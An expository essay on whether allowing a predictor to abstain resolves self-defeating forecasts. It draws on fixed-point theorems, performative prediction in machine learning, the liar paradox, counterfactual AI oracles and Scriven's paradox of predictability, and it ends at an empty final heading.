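# Does adding abstention as a possible forecast restore a self-consistent equilibrium?

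## Forecasts that change what they predict, and why some have no correct value

A self-altering forecast is a prediction whose publication changes the chance that it comes true. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, describe drivers who leave a concert, see on a navigation app that a small country road is the fastest way home, and congest that road until it is no longer the fastest. Social scientists call this kind of forecast self-defeating. When a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a clip and therefore displays it prominently, the visitor becomes more likely to watch it, which makes the forecast self-fulfilling.

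In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could not predict the course of the economy, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause activity that changed the outcome. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), which recounts this history and is the source of the video example, dates the first formal reply to 1954, when Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a correct public forecast exists under fairly mild conditions. When those conditions fail, there may be no number a predictor could publish and still be right. One proposed remedy lets the predictor abstain and counts abstention as another possible forecast.

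### The reaction function and the theorem of 1954

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished private from public forecasts. A private forecast is one the predictor does not announce. A public forecast reaches people who can act on it, and Grunberg and Modigliani asked whether it can still come true after those people act.

A predictor announces a probability p that an event will happen, and the reaction function f gives the probability f(p) that it happens after that announcement. A forecast is self-consistent, or a fixed point of f, if f(p) = p, meaning that it is still right after people have reacted to it. The residual |p - f(p)| is the distance between the announced probability and the resulting one. Forecasts are judged here against the event's probability rather than its single outcome, so a self-consistent forecast of 0.3 is right even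 if the event happens, provided that such events happen three times in ten after such an announcement.

The 1954 result is that a fixed point exists whenever f is continuous, meaning roughly that its curve has no jumps. For a single probability, the proof uses g(p) = f(p) - p, the height of the reaction curve above the diagonal, the line where announcement and result agree. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so g(0) = f(0) is at least 0 and g(1) = f(1) - 1 is at most 0. If f is continuous, so is g, and by the intermediate value theorem a continuous function that starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero must equal zero somewhere. At that point f(p) = p. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make the same argument with a pencil and a square. Nobody can join a point on the left edge to a point on the right edge, staying inside the square, without lifting the pencil or touching the diagonal.

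Grunberg and Modigliani wrote about prices. Simon applied the idea to elections, where a published forecast may draw voters towards the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or towards the trailing one (an underdog effect). The pencil argument is the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which extends it to several quantities at once.

The theorem establishes only that a correct prediction exists. To find it, the predictor must know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the announcement, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. In richer settings, even existence can fail. Using a model of general exchange under uncertainty, Jordan (1980) found in *On the Predictability of Economic Events* that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy,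 unless the prediction rests on a very narrow class of data.

Most critics have gone after continuity. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, collects three of their objections:

- In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share of the vote can take only eleven values, so no continuous curve describes it (Aubert, 1982).
- Voters treat a forecast of 42.8752% as if it were 43% (Øfsti and Østerberg, 1982).
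- Retailers who charge $39.99 instead of $40 are betting that demand drops abruptly at the round number (Henshel, 1995).

The first of these matters little when the forecast is a probability, because a candidate in a ten-voter town can have any chance of winning between 0 and 1. Rounding puts steps into the curve, but if the underlying reaction is gentle, the steps are small and the best available forecast is off by about a percentage point. The price example is more serious, because people there act on a cutoff, which can produce a large jump.

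Grunberg and Modigliani themselves made an exception for people who try to prove the forecast wrong. They compared predicting in this case to a game of matching coins in which one player has to show his coin first, and they thought the case had little empirical importance. Harel disagrees, and suggests that firms under price controls may create shortages on purpose to discredit the official who sets the price. This is hard to check because such firms would hide what they were doing. But a correct forecast can fail to exist even when nobody wants the predictor to fail.

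### A bank with no correct forecast

Suppose that a predictor publishes the probability that a certain bank will fail. A supervisor reads the forecast and rescues the bank if the published probability is above 50%. With a rescue the bank fails with probability 0.2, and without one it fails with probability 0.8. The reaction function is therefore

f(p) = 0.8 if p ≤ 0.5, and f(p) = 0.2 if p > 0.5.

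| Announced probability of failure | Supervisor's response | Resulting probability of failure | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | no rescue | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | no rescue | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.51 | rescue | 0.2 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | rescue | 0.2 | 0.6 |

No announcement matches its own result. Since f takes only the values 0.2 and 0.8, only those two announcements could match, and each produces the other. The smallest possible residual is 0.3, at an announcement of exactly 0.5. This is true even if the predictor knows the supervisor's rule and both probabilities perfectly, and could write down in private exactly what will follow from each announcement.

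The supervisor's reaction is contrarian, in that a high forecast of failure makes failure less likely than a low one does. But the bank example has no correct forecast because the supervisor uses a cutoff, not because the reaction is contrarian. If the supervisor instead rescued the bank with a probability equal to the published forecast p, the probability of failure would be 0.2p + 0.8(1 - p), or 0.8 - 0.6p. That reaction is just as contrarian, yet a forecast of 0.5 would be exactly right. Palacio-Vera reaches a similar conclusion in a model with many actors. Even with a sizeable share of "hermits", people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, a correct public prediction is possible as long as a correct private one is.

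### Downward and upward jumps

Not every cutoff has this effect. If no forecast is self-consistent, the reaction curve must somewhere jump downwards across the diagonal.

To see why, suppose f has no fixed point. Then f(0) is above 0 and f(1) is below 1, so the curve starts above the diagonal and ends below it. Let c be the upper limit (the supremum) of the announcements at which the curve is above the diagonal. If the curve is above the diagonal at c, it is below the diagonal everywhere to the right of c, so it drops as p moves past c. If the curve is below the diagonal at c, it is above the diagonal at announcements arbitrarily close to c on the left, so it drops on arrival at c. In both cases the curve crosses the diagonal without touching it.

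The jump rules out a correct forecast only if it crosses the diagonal. If the supervisor stepped in only when the published probability was above 0.9, a forecast of 0.8 would prompt no rescue and would be correct. If she stepped in at anything above 0.1, a forecast of 0.2 would be correct. With the failure probabilities held at 0.2 and 0.8, the bank has no correct forecast exactly when the cutoff is at least 0.2 and less than 0.8. With more complicated curves, a correct forecast can exist even when the jump crosses the diagonal, because the curve may climb back and meet the diagonal somewhere else.

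An upward jump can instead produce more than one correct forecast. Suppose there is no supervisor and depositors read the forecast. If it is below one half, they leave their money in the bank, which fails with probability 0.2. If it is one half or higher, they run, and the bank fails with probability 0.8. Forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 are therefore both self-consistent, and the predictor has no reason to prefer either on grounds of accuracy. Palacio-Vera also uses bank runs to illustrate a group of "trackers", who do what they expect others to do. A predictor facing trackers may have too many correct forecasts, and abstention does not solve that problem.

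### The same structure in machine learning

The same problem arises in machine learning when developers retrain models. They fit a model to past data and deploy it, people respond, the data change, and the developers fit the model again. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own deployment produces. Retraining such a model returns the same model, so it is a fixed point like the one described in 1954.

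Their example of a case without a stable point resembles the bank example. The model is a single number θ between 0 and 1, and the developers score it by its squared distance from the outcome. The outcome is certain to be 0 if θ is at least one half and 1 otherwise. A developer who deploys 0 observes 1 and switches to 1, then observes 0 and switches back, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A bank forecaster who kept correcting the last announcement would alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 in the same way.

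The example also shows how stability differs from performative optimality, which means having the lowest error on the data that the model itself brings about. The optimum here is θ = 1/2, even though it is never the best fit to the resulting data. Similarly, in the bank example, announcing 0.2 or 0.8 gives an expected squared error of 0.52, while announcing 0.5 gives 0.25. A predictor that minimised expected squared error would announce 0.5 while expecting the bank to fail with probability 0.8, so minimising error does not produce an honest forecast when no self-consistent one exists.

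Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable point if the loss function is well behaved and small changes in the model have sufficiently small effects on the data. This condition is stronger than continuity, because a continuous reaction can still be too sharp for retraining to converge. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) removes the restriction on reactions, but it lets the predictor choose among models at random and uses a weaker notion of stability.

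### Do real thresholds produce real jumps?

Farina and Perdomo name decisions based on a cutoff as a common source of discontinuity, and their evidence comes from public schools in Wisconsin. From 2012 to 2023, the state ran a Dropout Early Warning System, which estimated each middle-school student's probability of graduating from high school on time and used it to sort students into low, moderate and high risk. Education officials advised schools to attend to high-risk students first.

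Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, used the cutoff between the labels as a natural experiment. The system adds a margin of about 0.03 to each score and labels the student high-risk if the sum is below 0.785. Students just on either side of the cutoff are nearly alike apart from the label, so a jump in graduation rates there estimates the label's effect (a regression discontinuity design). The comparison covered 1,888 students within 0.01 of the cutoff, in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year. Labeling a student high-risk rather than moderate-risk raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from -2.0 to 11.6 and a p-value of 0.17. The estimate for moderate-risk rather than low-risk was 2.2 points, with an interval from -2.7 to 7.1.

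Both estimates are in the contrarian direction, which the study describes as "self-negating prophecies", but neither rules out that the labels had no effect. Farina and Perdomo cite the study as showing a discontinuous jump, which is a stronger claim than these figures support. Any effect may have been weak because the label did not determine what anyone would do next. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that schools had no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded which interventions followed.

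Even a true jump of 4.8 points would be less than a tenth of the 60-point drop in the bank example, and it would probably not straddle the diagonal. The Wisconsin scores understate students' chances: moderate-risk students had scores of roughly 0.755 to 0.815, yet 83% of them graduated on time. The reaction curve therefore seems to run above the diagonal on both sides of the cutoff. Wisconsin is good evidence that institutions attach cutoffs to published predictions, but only weak evidence that outcomes jump at those cutoffs. A supervisor with a firm rule and the power to rescue a bank could produce a much larger jump, though this is inferred from the rule rather than measured.

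### Adding silence to the list of forecasts

The proposal is to let a predictor who is asked for a forecast either report a number from 0 to 1 or abstain, which means visibly giving no number. Abstention is also called silence. The predictor announces a self-consistent number if it finds one and abstains if it finds none, as with the bank. This way, it avoids publishing a probability that publication itself would make wrong.

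When the predictor abstains, the supervisor sees that no forecast came and must still decide whether to rescue the bank. Let s, the reaction to silence, be the probability that the bank fails after an abstention. Then s is 0.8 if she treats silence as no reason to act, and 0.2 if she takes it as a warning and rescues the bank. Her rule about published probabilities above 50% does not determine which she will do, so s has to be specified separately from the function f. Whether abstention restores a self-consistent equilibrium depends on s and on what it would mean for an abstention to be correct.

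## What it could mean for silence to be self-consistent

A forecast is self-consistent if it equals the probability of the event once the forecast has been announced. An abstention contains no number, so it is unclear what that probability would have to equal. The simplest way to include abstention is to add it to the list of possible reports and leave the self-consistency equation unchanged.

### Why silence never solves the original equation

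Write ⊥ for silence, and let the predictor choose any report r from the enlarged report space [0,1] ∪ {⊥}. The enlarged reaction function F gives the probability of the event after each report:

F(p) = f(p) for every number p, and F(⊥) = s.

The equation "report = result" is now F(r) = r, and it has exactly the same solutions as f(p) = p. Suppose F(r) = r. Every value of F is the probability of an event, never an abstention, so r is a number and f(r) = r. Conversely, every fixed point of f is a fixed point of F, since the two functions agree on numbers.

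The proof holds for any s, whether or not f is continuous. The bank had no self-consistent number, so the enlarged equation has no solution for it either. Calling silence a bad forecast that misses by some amount would also be misleading, because a residual is a distance between two numbers, and the distance between ⊥ and 0.8 is undefined.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, faces the same problem in different notation. His predictor reports a set of probabilities, and he treats the empty set as a refusal to answer. If a report is right when the resulting probability belongs to the reported set, a refusal can never be right, because nothing belongs to the empty set.

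### Correcting wrong numbers to silence

One could change the equation instead. Consider a rule T that keeps a report if it matches its own result and replaces it with silence if it does not:

T(r) = r if F(r) = r, and T(r) = ⊥ otherwise.

Silence is a fixed point of T for every reaction function and every value of s, because T sends every report that fails the test F(r) = r to silence, and silence itself fails. For the bank, 0.8 and ⊥ both fail the test, so T replaces 0.8 with ⊥ and then leaves ⊥ unchanged. Silence therefore resembles the missing equilibrium only because of how the rule is written.

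If the rule instead sent every failing report to 0.7, then 0.7 would be a fixed point of the rule. It would still be an incorrect forecast, because publishing it makes the supervisor rescue the bank, which then fails with probability 0.2.

A fixed point of a correction rule is a correct forecast only if the rule replaces each report with what the report brings about. Silence is not a fixed point of that rule. If the supervisor does nothing when no forecast appears, the rule moves the predictor from ⊥ to 0.8, and then back and forth between 0.2 and 0.8. The rule T is still a sensible way to avoid publishing wrong numbers, and it always reaches a stopping point. But to say that silence is correct, and not just that the procedure ends there, one has to specify what the predictor conveys by abstaining.

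### Silence that asserts nothing

On the most cautious reading, which we can call the empty reading, a predictor who abstains makes no claim, so no outcome can show it to be wrong. This applies to the bank whether s is 0.2 or 0.8. It also applies to a fair coin toss and to the supervisor who rescues the bank with probability equal to the published forecast, even though a forecast of 0.5 would have been exactly right in both cases.

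On the empty reading, abstention is therefore a report that nothing can falsify, whatever the reaction function. A predictor that abstained on every question would also be self-consistent in this sense. Grunberg and Modigliani's result was interesting because it gave the public a number to rely on, which abstention does not. Heitzig finds the same defect in reporting the whole interval from 0 to 1, which no outcome can contradict.

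Abstaining still has an advantage over minimising expected squared error, because a predictor that abstains never has to state a probability it does not believe. This makes the predictor more honest, but it leaves the supervisor no better informed about the bank.

### Silence as a default number

People often take the absence of a message to mean something definite. A household with a working smoke alarm takes silence to mean that there is no fire. Similarly, the supervisor might take the absence of a forecast to mean that the bank is in its usual condition, with, say, a 0.3 probability of failure. On this default reading, silence stands for a number d that the predictor and the audience both understand.

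If the supervisor responds to silence exactly as she would to a published d, then silence is just another way to publish d. So s = f(d), and the forecast she infers from silence is right only if f(d) = d. A default of 0.3 is below her cutoff, so she does not rescue the bank, and it fails with probability 0.8 rather than 0.3. No other default works either, because no d satisfies f(d) = d for this bank.

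The supervisor might, however, respond differently to a 0.3 she infers from silence than to a published 0.3. The default is then correct if s = d. A default of 0.3 is still wrong, because s is either 0.2 or 0.8, but a default of 0.8 could be correct. Suppose the supervisor rescues the bank only after reading a number above 50%, and takes silence to mean 0.8. When no number appears, she does nothing, and the bank fails with probability 0.8, as she expected. Silence is then self-consistent, which no published number can be, but only because she acts on what is published and not on what she believes.

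Publishing an accurate private forecast can also make it wrong when there is no cutoff. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks a predictor how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. If the predictor abstains, the start-up succeeds with probability 0.4. If the predictor publishes 0.4, the probability falls to about 0.31. The private forecast after an abstention is s by definition, so it is right as long as the predictor keeps it private. Publishing it changes the probability of success to f(s), which may be quite different.

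### Silence as a claim that no number would come true

A predictor that abstains only when every number would be wrong gives its audience a reason to read the silence in a third way, as the claim

for every p in [0,1], f(p) ≠ p.

On this reading, which we can call the no-number reading, silence expresses a claim that can be true or false. The claim is true of the bank as long as the supervisor uses a cutoff of 50%. With a cutoff of 90% it would be false, because a forecast of 0.8 would come true.

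By staying silent, the predictor conveys that no number would work, and the truth of that claim does not depend on s, the reaction to silence. The claim can be true whether the bank then fails with probability 0.2, 0.8 or anything else. The effects of silence therefore cannot falsify it, but the supervisor also learns nothing directly about the bank. She can conclude only that her rule, or somebody else's, contains a sharp threshold, because only a downward jump can rule out every forecast.

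On this reading, every reaction function f has a correct report, even if f is discontinuous, because either some number is self-consistent or silence is true. This follows simply from the fact that f either has a fixed point or does not, so it doesn't improve on the 1954 theorem, which proves that a fixed point exists when f is continuous. Allowing silence as a report only gives a name to the case where no fixed point exists.

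This reading also requires the predictor to know that no number would come true. For that, it must know how people would react to every possible announcement, even though it can make only one on any occasion. A predictor that searched and found nothing can claim only that it knows of no number that would come true. The audience must also know why the predictor abstains. In the AI design from *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a no-prediction symbol can mean that releasing the answer looked too dangerous, whether or not some number would have come true.

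### When the audience changes its rule on hearing silence

Suppose the supervisor understands the abstention to mean that no numerical forecast would come true. She sees that her cutoff makes the bank unpredictable. Because she wants a usable forecast, she drops the cutoff and decides to rescue the bank with a probability equal to the predictor's next forecast. Under that rule, a forecast of 0.5 would come true. Was the predictor wrong to abstain?

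Whether the claim is still true depends on whether it is backward-looking or forward-looking. The backward-looking claim is that no number would have come true if the predictor had announced it instead of abstaining. This is still true, because the supervisor changed her cutoff in response to the abstention and would have kept it if the predictor had announced any number.

The forward-looking claim is that no number would come true if the predictor announced it *from now on*. This is false, because 0.5 would. Suppose further that the supervisor gives up her cutoff whenever the predictor abstains, and only then. If the predictor announces a number first, she still applies the cutoff, and the number turns out wrong. If the predictor abstains, it conveys that no later number will come true, but abstaining also removes the cutoff, which makes that claim false. So even with abstention allowed,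 no report is correct, which is the same problem as before.

So if the supervisor's dispositions change, the no-number reading holds only in its backward-looking form. In practice, nobody can check that claim afterwards by announcing a number, because the supervisor no longer reacts as it describes. A predictor might reasonably prefer to make the forward-looking claim false, since it could then follow its silence with a forecast of 0.5 and be right. The silence would then work as a request that the supervisor change her rule, and its value would not depend on whether the claim is true.

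### The comparison with the liar paradox

Self-defeating forecasts resemble the liar paradox, in which the sentence "this sentence is false" is false if it is true and true if it is false. Several philosophers have extended the paradox to probabilities. Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, studies the sentence π, "the probability of π is not at least 1/2". Suppose an agent is always certain about her own degrees of belief. If she gives π a probability of at least 1/2, she is certain that π is false and should give it 0. If she gives it less, she is certain that π is true and should give it 1.

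In a later chapter, *Indeterminate Truth and Credences*, Campbell-Moore describes an everyday case with almost the same reaction function as the bank. You will forget your passport if your confidence that you will remember it is at least one half, and remember it if your confidence is lower. She treats this as a parallel to the liar paradox, because every degree of confidence undermines itself. The bank's predictor can keep its forecast private, but keeping quiet does not solve the passport problem, because your confidence affects the outcome even if you never publish it. Campbell-Moore instead has to change what counts as a state of belief, by allowing a person's degree of confidence to be indeterminate.

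*Outline of a Theory of Truth* (Kripke, 1975) gives the best-known treatment of the liar sentence as neither true nor false. In it, "true" applies to some sentences, fails to apply to others, and is undefined for the rest. It starts out undefined for every sentence. At each stage, sentences that have come out true join the first group, those that have come out false join the second, and no sentence later leaves its group. Eventually a stage adds nothing new, so repeating the process leaves the interpretation of "true" unchanged. Kripke calls such an interpretation a fixed point, and the liar has no truth value in any fixed point.

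Much of this carries over to forecasts. Kripke points out that an ordinary remark can become paradoxical because of the facts around it. His example is Jones saying that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false, which is normally unproblematic. But suppose this is Jones's only remark about Watergate, and Nixon's assertions about it are evenly split between true and false apart from one, which is that everything Jones says about Watergate is true. Then both remarks are paradoxical. Similarly, "the bank will fail with probability 0.8" is an ordinary forecast that defeats itself only because of the supervisor's cutoff, so the predictor cannot tell from the number alone that it is self-defeating.

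"This sentence is true" is a counterpart to the depositors who made forecasts of both 0.2 and 0.8 self-consistent. It can be called either true or false without contradiction, and Kripke regards the choice as arbitrary.

The analogy with Kripke's theory fails because the predictor's silence does not reproduce itself. In Kripke's theory, if a sentence has no truth value, then its negation has none either, so a liar sentence that starts out undefined is still undefined once we work out what follows. This is why his fixed points exist. When the predictor stays silent, the bank still fails with some definite probability s, so silence does not lead back to silence. Kripke warns against counting the gap as one more value: "'Undefined' is not an extra truth value". Adding ⊥ to the list of forecasts and expecting it to solve F(r) = r makes much the same mistake.

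### The strengthened liar and a strengthened forecast

Treating the liar as neither true nor false runs into a further difficulty with the strengthened liar, "this sentence is not true". If this sentence is neither true nor false, then it is not true. But that is what it states, so it seems to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) explains that "not true" covers both false sentences and those that are neither true nor false, so giving up the rule that every sentence is true or false does not block the argument. Philosophers call it revenge when the notion that solved the first paradox can be used to construct a second.

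One can build a forecasting question in the same way, by asking the predictor for the probability that it does not answer this same question with a number above one half. The event happens if the predictor answers 0.5 or less and does not happen if it answers anything higher, so no number is self-consistent. The event also happens if the predictor stays silent, because it has then not given a number above one half. "Not above one half" covers both the low numbers and silence, just as "not true" covers both falsehood and the gap. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) has a similar example, the claim "you will assign probability <80% to this claim at precisely 10am tomorrow".

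But abstaining does not lead to a contradiction. The event happens with probability 1, and the predictor can know this privately, having stated nothing to the contrary. A predictor can abstain without claiming anything, whereas a philosopher who calls the strengthened liar neither true nor false makes a claim about the sentence, and the contradiction comes from that claim.

Whether the revenge problem arises therefore depends on how one reads the silence. It cannot arise on the empty reading, because silence then makes no claim to refute, or on the backward-looking form of the no-number reading, whose truth does not depend on what silence causes. It can arise on the default reading, because silence may produce a probability other than d. It can also arise for the forward-looking claim, which the supervisor made false by dropping her cutoff.

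In every case, a milder problem remains because the predictor knows something it cannot say. For Gaifman (1992), this is the puzzle of the strengthened liar. We conclude that a certain sentence is not true, but we seem unable to express this conclusion without repeating the sentence or an equivalent one. Kripke accepts a limitation of this kind. In his theory the liar is not true, in the sense that no stage makes it true, but nobody can assert this in the language that the theory describes. Asserting it requires a richer language, which Kripke counts as a possible weakness of his approach. The limitation may not be universal. *On Languages That Contain Their Own Ungroundedness Predicate* (Wintein, 2011) specifies circumstances in which one can truly state, within a language, which of its sentences lack a truth value.

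The bank's predictor is in a similar position if s is 0.8. It correctly assigns failure a probability of 0.8, but if it reports this to the supervisor, she rescues the bank. The obstacle here is causal rather than logical. An economist in another country can publish the same figure without making it wrong, as long as the supervisor never reads it. An audience with no influence on the bank plays the part of Kripke's richer language.

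### A more demanding standard

None of these readings requires the supervisor to end up with an accurate view of the bank. Suppose she does nothing after the abstention, so that s is 0.8, but she puts the chance of failure at 0.3. The predictor has published nothing false, and if its abstention meant that no number would have come true, that was correct. Her estimate of the chance of failure is still off by 0.5.

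A stricter test looks at her belief instead of the predictor's statement. Let q be the probability that the audience gives to the event after the predictor abstains. On this standard, silence is self-consistent if

q = s.

Unlike the empty reading, this one can fail. It also depends on what happens after silence, which the no-number reading does not. It resembles a default number that the audience works out for itself. It can also be circular in the same way as f(p) = p, because the supervisor's belief may affect whether she rescues the bank, and therefore s. For s to be 0.8, she must believe that the bank will probably fail and still leave it alone. She might do so if only a published forecast can trigger a rescue, but not if her own belief is enough.

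## When the audience can work out the forecast behind the silence

A predictor that abstains still has a private forecast, s, and the supervisor can often work it out from her own rule, her rough knowledge of how weak the bank is, and the predictor's abstention. If she concludes that the bank will fail with probability 0.8, she is as well informed as if the predictor had published 0.8, and she may act the same way.

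### A correct belief must also be a fixed point

Suppose her rule is to rescue the bank whenever she thinks it more than 50% likely to fail, whether she got that figure from a forecast, a newspaper or her own reasoning. Her reaction is then belief-driven. Let b be the probability that she gives to failure after any message from the predictor, so that after an abstention b is the q of the stricter test. Three assumptions cannot all hold:

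- The reaction is belief-driven, so any message that leaves her with belief b leads to failure with probability f(b).
- Her belief is correct, so the bank fails with probability b.
- The reaction function f has no fixed point.

If the reaction is belief-driven and her belief b is correct, then b = f(b), so b is a fixed point. This argument doesn't depend on the content of the message, so it applies to numbers, silence and any other signal.

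It also follows that an abstention is unnecessary whenever it leaves the supervisor with a correct belief b, because then f(b) = b and the predictor could have published b instead. For the original bank, no such b exists. Whatever belief b the supervisor forms after an abstention, her error equals the residual the predictor would have had if it had published b, which is at least 0.3.

The assumption that f has no fixed point holds for the bank as long as she applies a sharp cutoff and does not randomise at the threshold. "Correct" here means correct for this bank, not just on average over many cases in which the predictor abstains.

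Harel treats it as normal for a prediction to change what people do by changing what they believe. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that a prediction is defeated because people understand it, not because somebody publishes it. In one of his examples, an insurance agent looks at a driver's record and refuses him collision cover. The agent has announced no forecast, but the driver can tell that the agent expects another serious accident, and he may drive more carefully. A predictor's abstention could reveal its forecast in the same way.

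### Reasoning onward from the silence

A supervisor who tries to work out s for the bank gets into a regress. Say she starts from the bank's usual failure probability of 0.3 and then asks what the predictor must be expecting.

| Steps of reasoning after the abstention | Her belief | Her response | Resulting probability of failure | Her error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | no rescue | 0.8 | 0.5 |
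| 1 | 0.8 | rescue | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | no rescue | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.8 | rescue | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Thinking harder does not help her, and her error is smallest when she does not think about the silence at all. A predictor that knows how many steps she will take knows s exactly, so in every row its private forecast is correct and her belief is wrong.

A milder reaction gives a different result. Suppose a second bank's depositors withdraw somewhat more money the likelier they think failure is, so that f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. If they ignore the predictor's silence, the bank fails with probability 0.4. If they infer 0.4, some withdraw money and the probability rises to 0.5. If they infer that, it rises to 0.55, then 0.575, and so on. Each step halves the distance to the fixed point, 0.6. Depositors who reason far enough end up correctly believing that the probability of failure is 0.6.

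But s is then 0.6 instead of 0.4, because the reaction to silence depends on how far the audience has reasoned. And since 0.6 is a fixed point, the predictor did not need to abstain. The reasoning converges because each step multiplies the distance from the fixed point by the slope of f, which is 0.5 here. For the supervisor who rescues the bank with a probability equal to the forecast, the slope is -0.6, so each step of her reasoning overshoots 0.5 but ends closer to it than the step before.

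A forum post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, imagines a machine that could go through these steps even if no audience did. The machine forecasts by simulating the world, which contains the machine, so it simulates a copy of itself, which simulates another copy. Suppose each copy underestimates its computing power and therefore gives the next one less, until a copy near the bottom runs out and crashes. The crash produces no number, so it takes the place of silence. The copy just above predicts what happens after the crash, which is s. The next one up predicts what happens after a forecast of s, which is f(s), and the one above that predicts f(f(s)).

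The post's claim that every layer brings the forecast one step closer to a fixed point holds for the second bank but not for the original one. Ten layers starting from 0.4 give the second bank a forecast of 0.5996. For the original bank, the layers alternate between 0.8 and 0.2, so the final forecast depends on whether the number of layers is odd or even, and it is wrong either way. In the comments, the author concedes that convergence is not certain for a related procedure, in which a predictor keeps revising its story about the future until forecast and outcome agree.

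### Forecasting what happens when nobody reads the forecast

Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle, a design for an AI system that only answers questions, avoids the regress by forecasting what would happen if nobody read its answer. A random process sometimes erases the answer before anyone can read it, and the developers score the system only on those occasions. The system can't improve its score with a self-fulfilling answer, because nobody reads the scored answers. Its best answer is s, the probability of the event when people see a blank. On all other occasions, people read that same number, which a silent predictor would have kept private.

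If the supervisor does nothing when she sees a blank, the oracle's answer for the bank is 0.8. When the answer gets through, she rescues the bank, which then fails with probability 0.2. The 0.8 is correct as a forecast for the case of an erasure, but anyone who takes it as a forecast of what will happen now is off by 0.6.

Heitzig objects to counterfactual questions because their premise, "assuming I never learn this answer", is false once you have read the answer. He adds that it was false from the start, because you knew you would read it. If the outcome depends on what you believe, the answer describes a different world from yours. The objection applies a little less to Armstrong's version, since erasures do happen and nobody can be sure in advance that they will read the answer. But the premise is still false whenever someone has an answer to use.

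This matters less if the supervisor wants to know what to do rather than what will happen. To decide whether to rescue the bank, she needs to know that it fails with probability 0.8 without a rescue and 0.2 with one. The forum post recommends asking for forecasts of this type, first one that assumes everyone ignores it and then one that assumes a particular action. The predictor could publish both figures for the bank, and both would be correct whatever the supervisor did. For many purposes this is probably more useful than silence, though it doesn't answer the original question of how likely the bank is to fail.

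An erased answer also differs from an abstention. Heitzig suggests treating a refusal to answer as a baseline that gives the audience no information. This fits a random erasure better than a deliberate abstention, which can reveal that somebody is using a threshold, so s can differ between the two. Even after an erasure, the supervisor may wonder what the answer was. If her reaction is belief-driven and she works out the answer correctly, s must equal f(s), which is impossible for this bank. The oracle can therefore be right about the bank only if people who see a blank do not work out the answer it replaced.

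### Can the audience reproduce the forecast?

Philosophers have debated this as the paradox of predictability. Scriven considered a person who wants to falsify any prediction of his own choices and suspects that somebody has secretly made one. If he has the predictor's data and enough computing power, he can repeat the predictor's calculation and then do something else, which makes any definite prediction implied by the data false. Scriven thought this went well beyond the familiar point that one should not tell people one's predictions about them, because here the prediction cannot be made even in secret.

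If he is right, an abstaining predictor may not even have a correct private forecast. Suppose the supervisor can work out the private forecast exactly and acts on it. If it is 0.8, she rescues the bank, and the forecast is as wrong as it would have been if published.

Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, replied that Scriven had relied on a hidden assumption that both sides can finish their calculations, which they called the Compatibility Premise. The predictor has to allow for the supervisor's calculation, and she has to duplicate the predictor's, so the work each must do depends on how much the other can do. For any given supervisor, a powerful enough predictor can finish, and vice versa, but it does not follow that there is a pair in which both finish.

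Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to think such a pair exists, and they took Scriven's conclusion as a reason to think it does not. Giving the supervisor unlimited time would not help him either, because the predictor could have unlimited time too, and then neither would ever stop unless the premise is true.

Their reply does not undermine the argument about correct beliefs, but it shows how a forecast can stay private. If the predictor finishes its reasoning and the supervisor runs out of time, she acts on a half-finished belief, the predictor knows what she will do, and its forecast of s is correct. Abstention then works for the predictor because the supervisor has not had time to work out the forecast behind it. If the predictor runs out of time instead, it can only guess what she will do.

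Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, point out that a predictor could succeed by waiting until the other side has no time left to react. They regard this as hardly a prediction, so they set in advance the time by which the predictor must answer. A forecast of 0.8 issued after the last moment for a rescue would come true, but it would be of no use to the supervisor.

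They also explain that she can defy an unannounced forecast only if her action and the forecast have a common causal history. In practice, she must be able to get enough of the information that determined the forecast. A predictor with data she lacks can therefore abstain and still be right. Scriven accepted this but warned that the advantage may not last. If the predictor acts on what it knows, the other side is likely to realize it has underestimated the predictor's information.

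A theorem in *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) gives Scriven's idea a precise form. For any deterministic prediction program with a stated limit on its running time, one can construct an experiment that runs the program on a description of the experiment itself, then records the opposite of the first binary digit the program predicts. The program's forecast is wrong even though nobody has announced it. Because each experiment is built from one particular program, the construction supports the claim that every predictor has some experiment it cannot predict. Lewis and Richardson accepted the corresponding claim about avoiders, but rejected the claim that a single avoider could defeat every possible predictor.

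The program in the theorem has to produce a forecast. If it could return a blank, the experiment would have no digit to reverse and would need another instruction for that case. But an experiment that can run the whole program could also read any forecast the program computed but didn't print, so that forecast would not be private.

### Devices that wait for a revealed prediction

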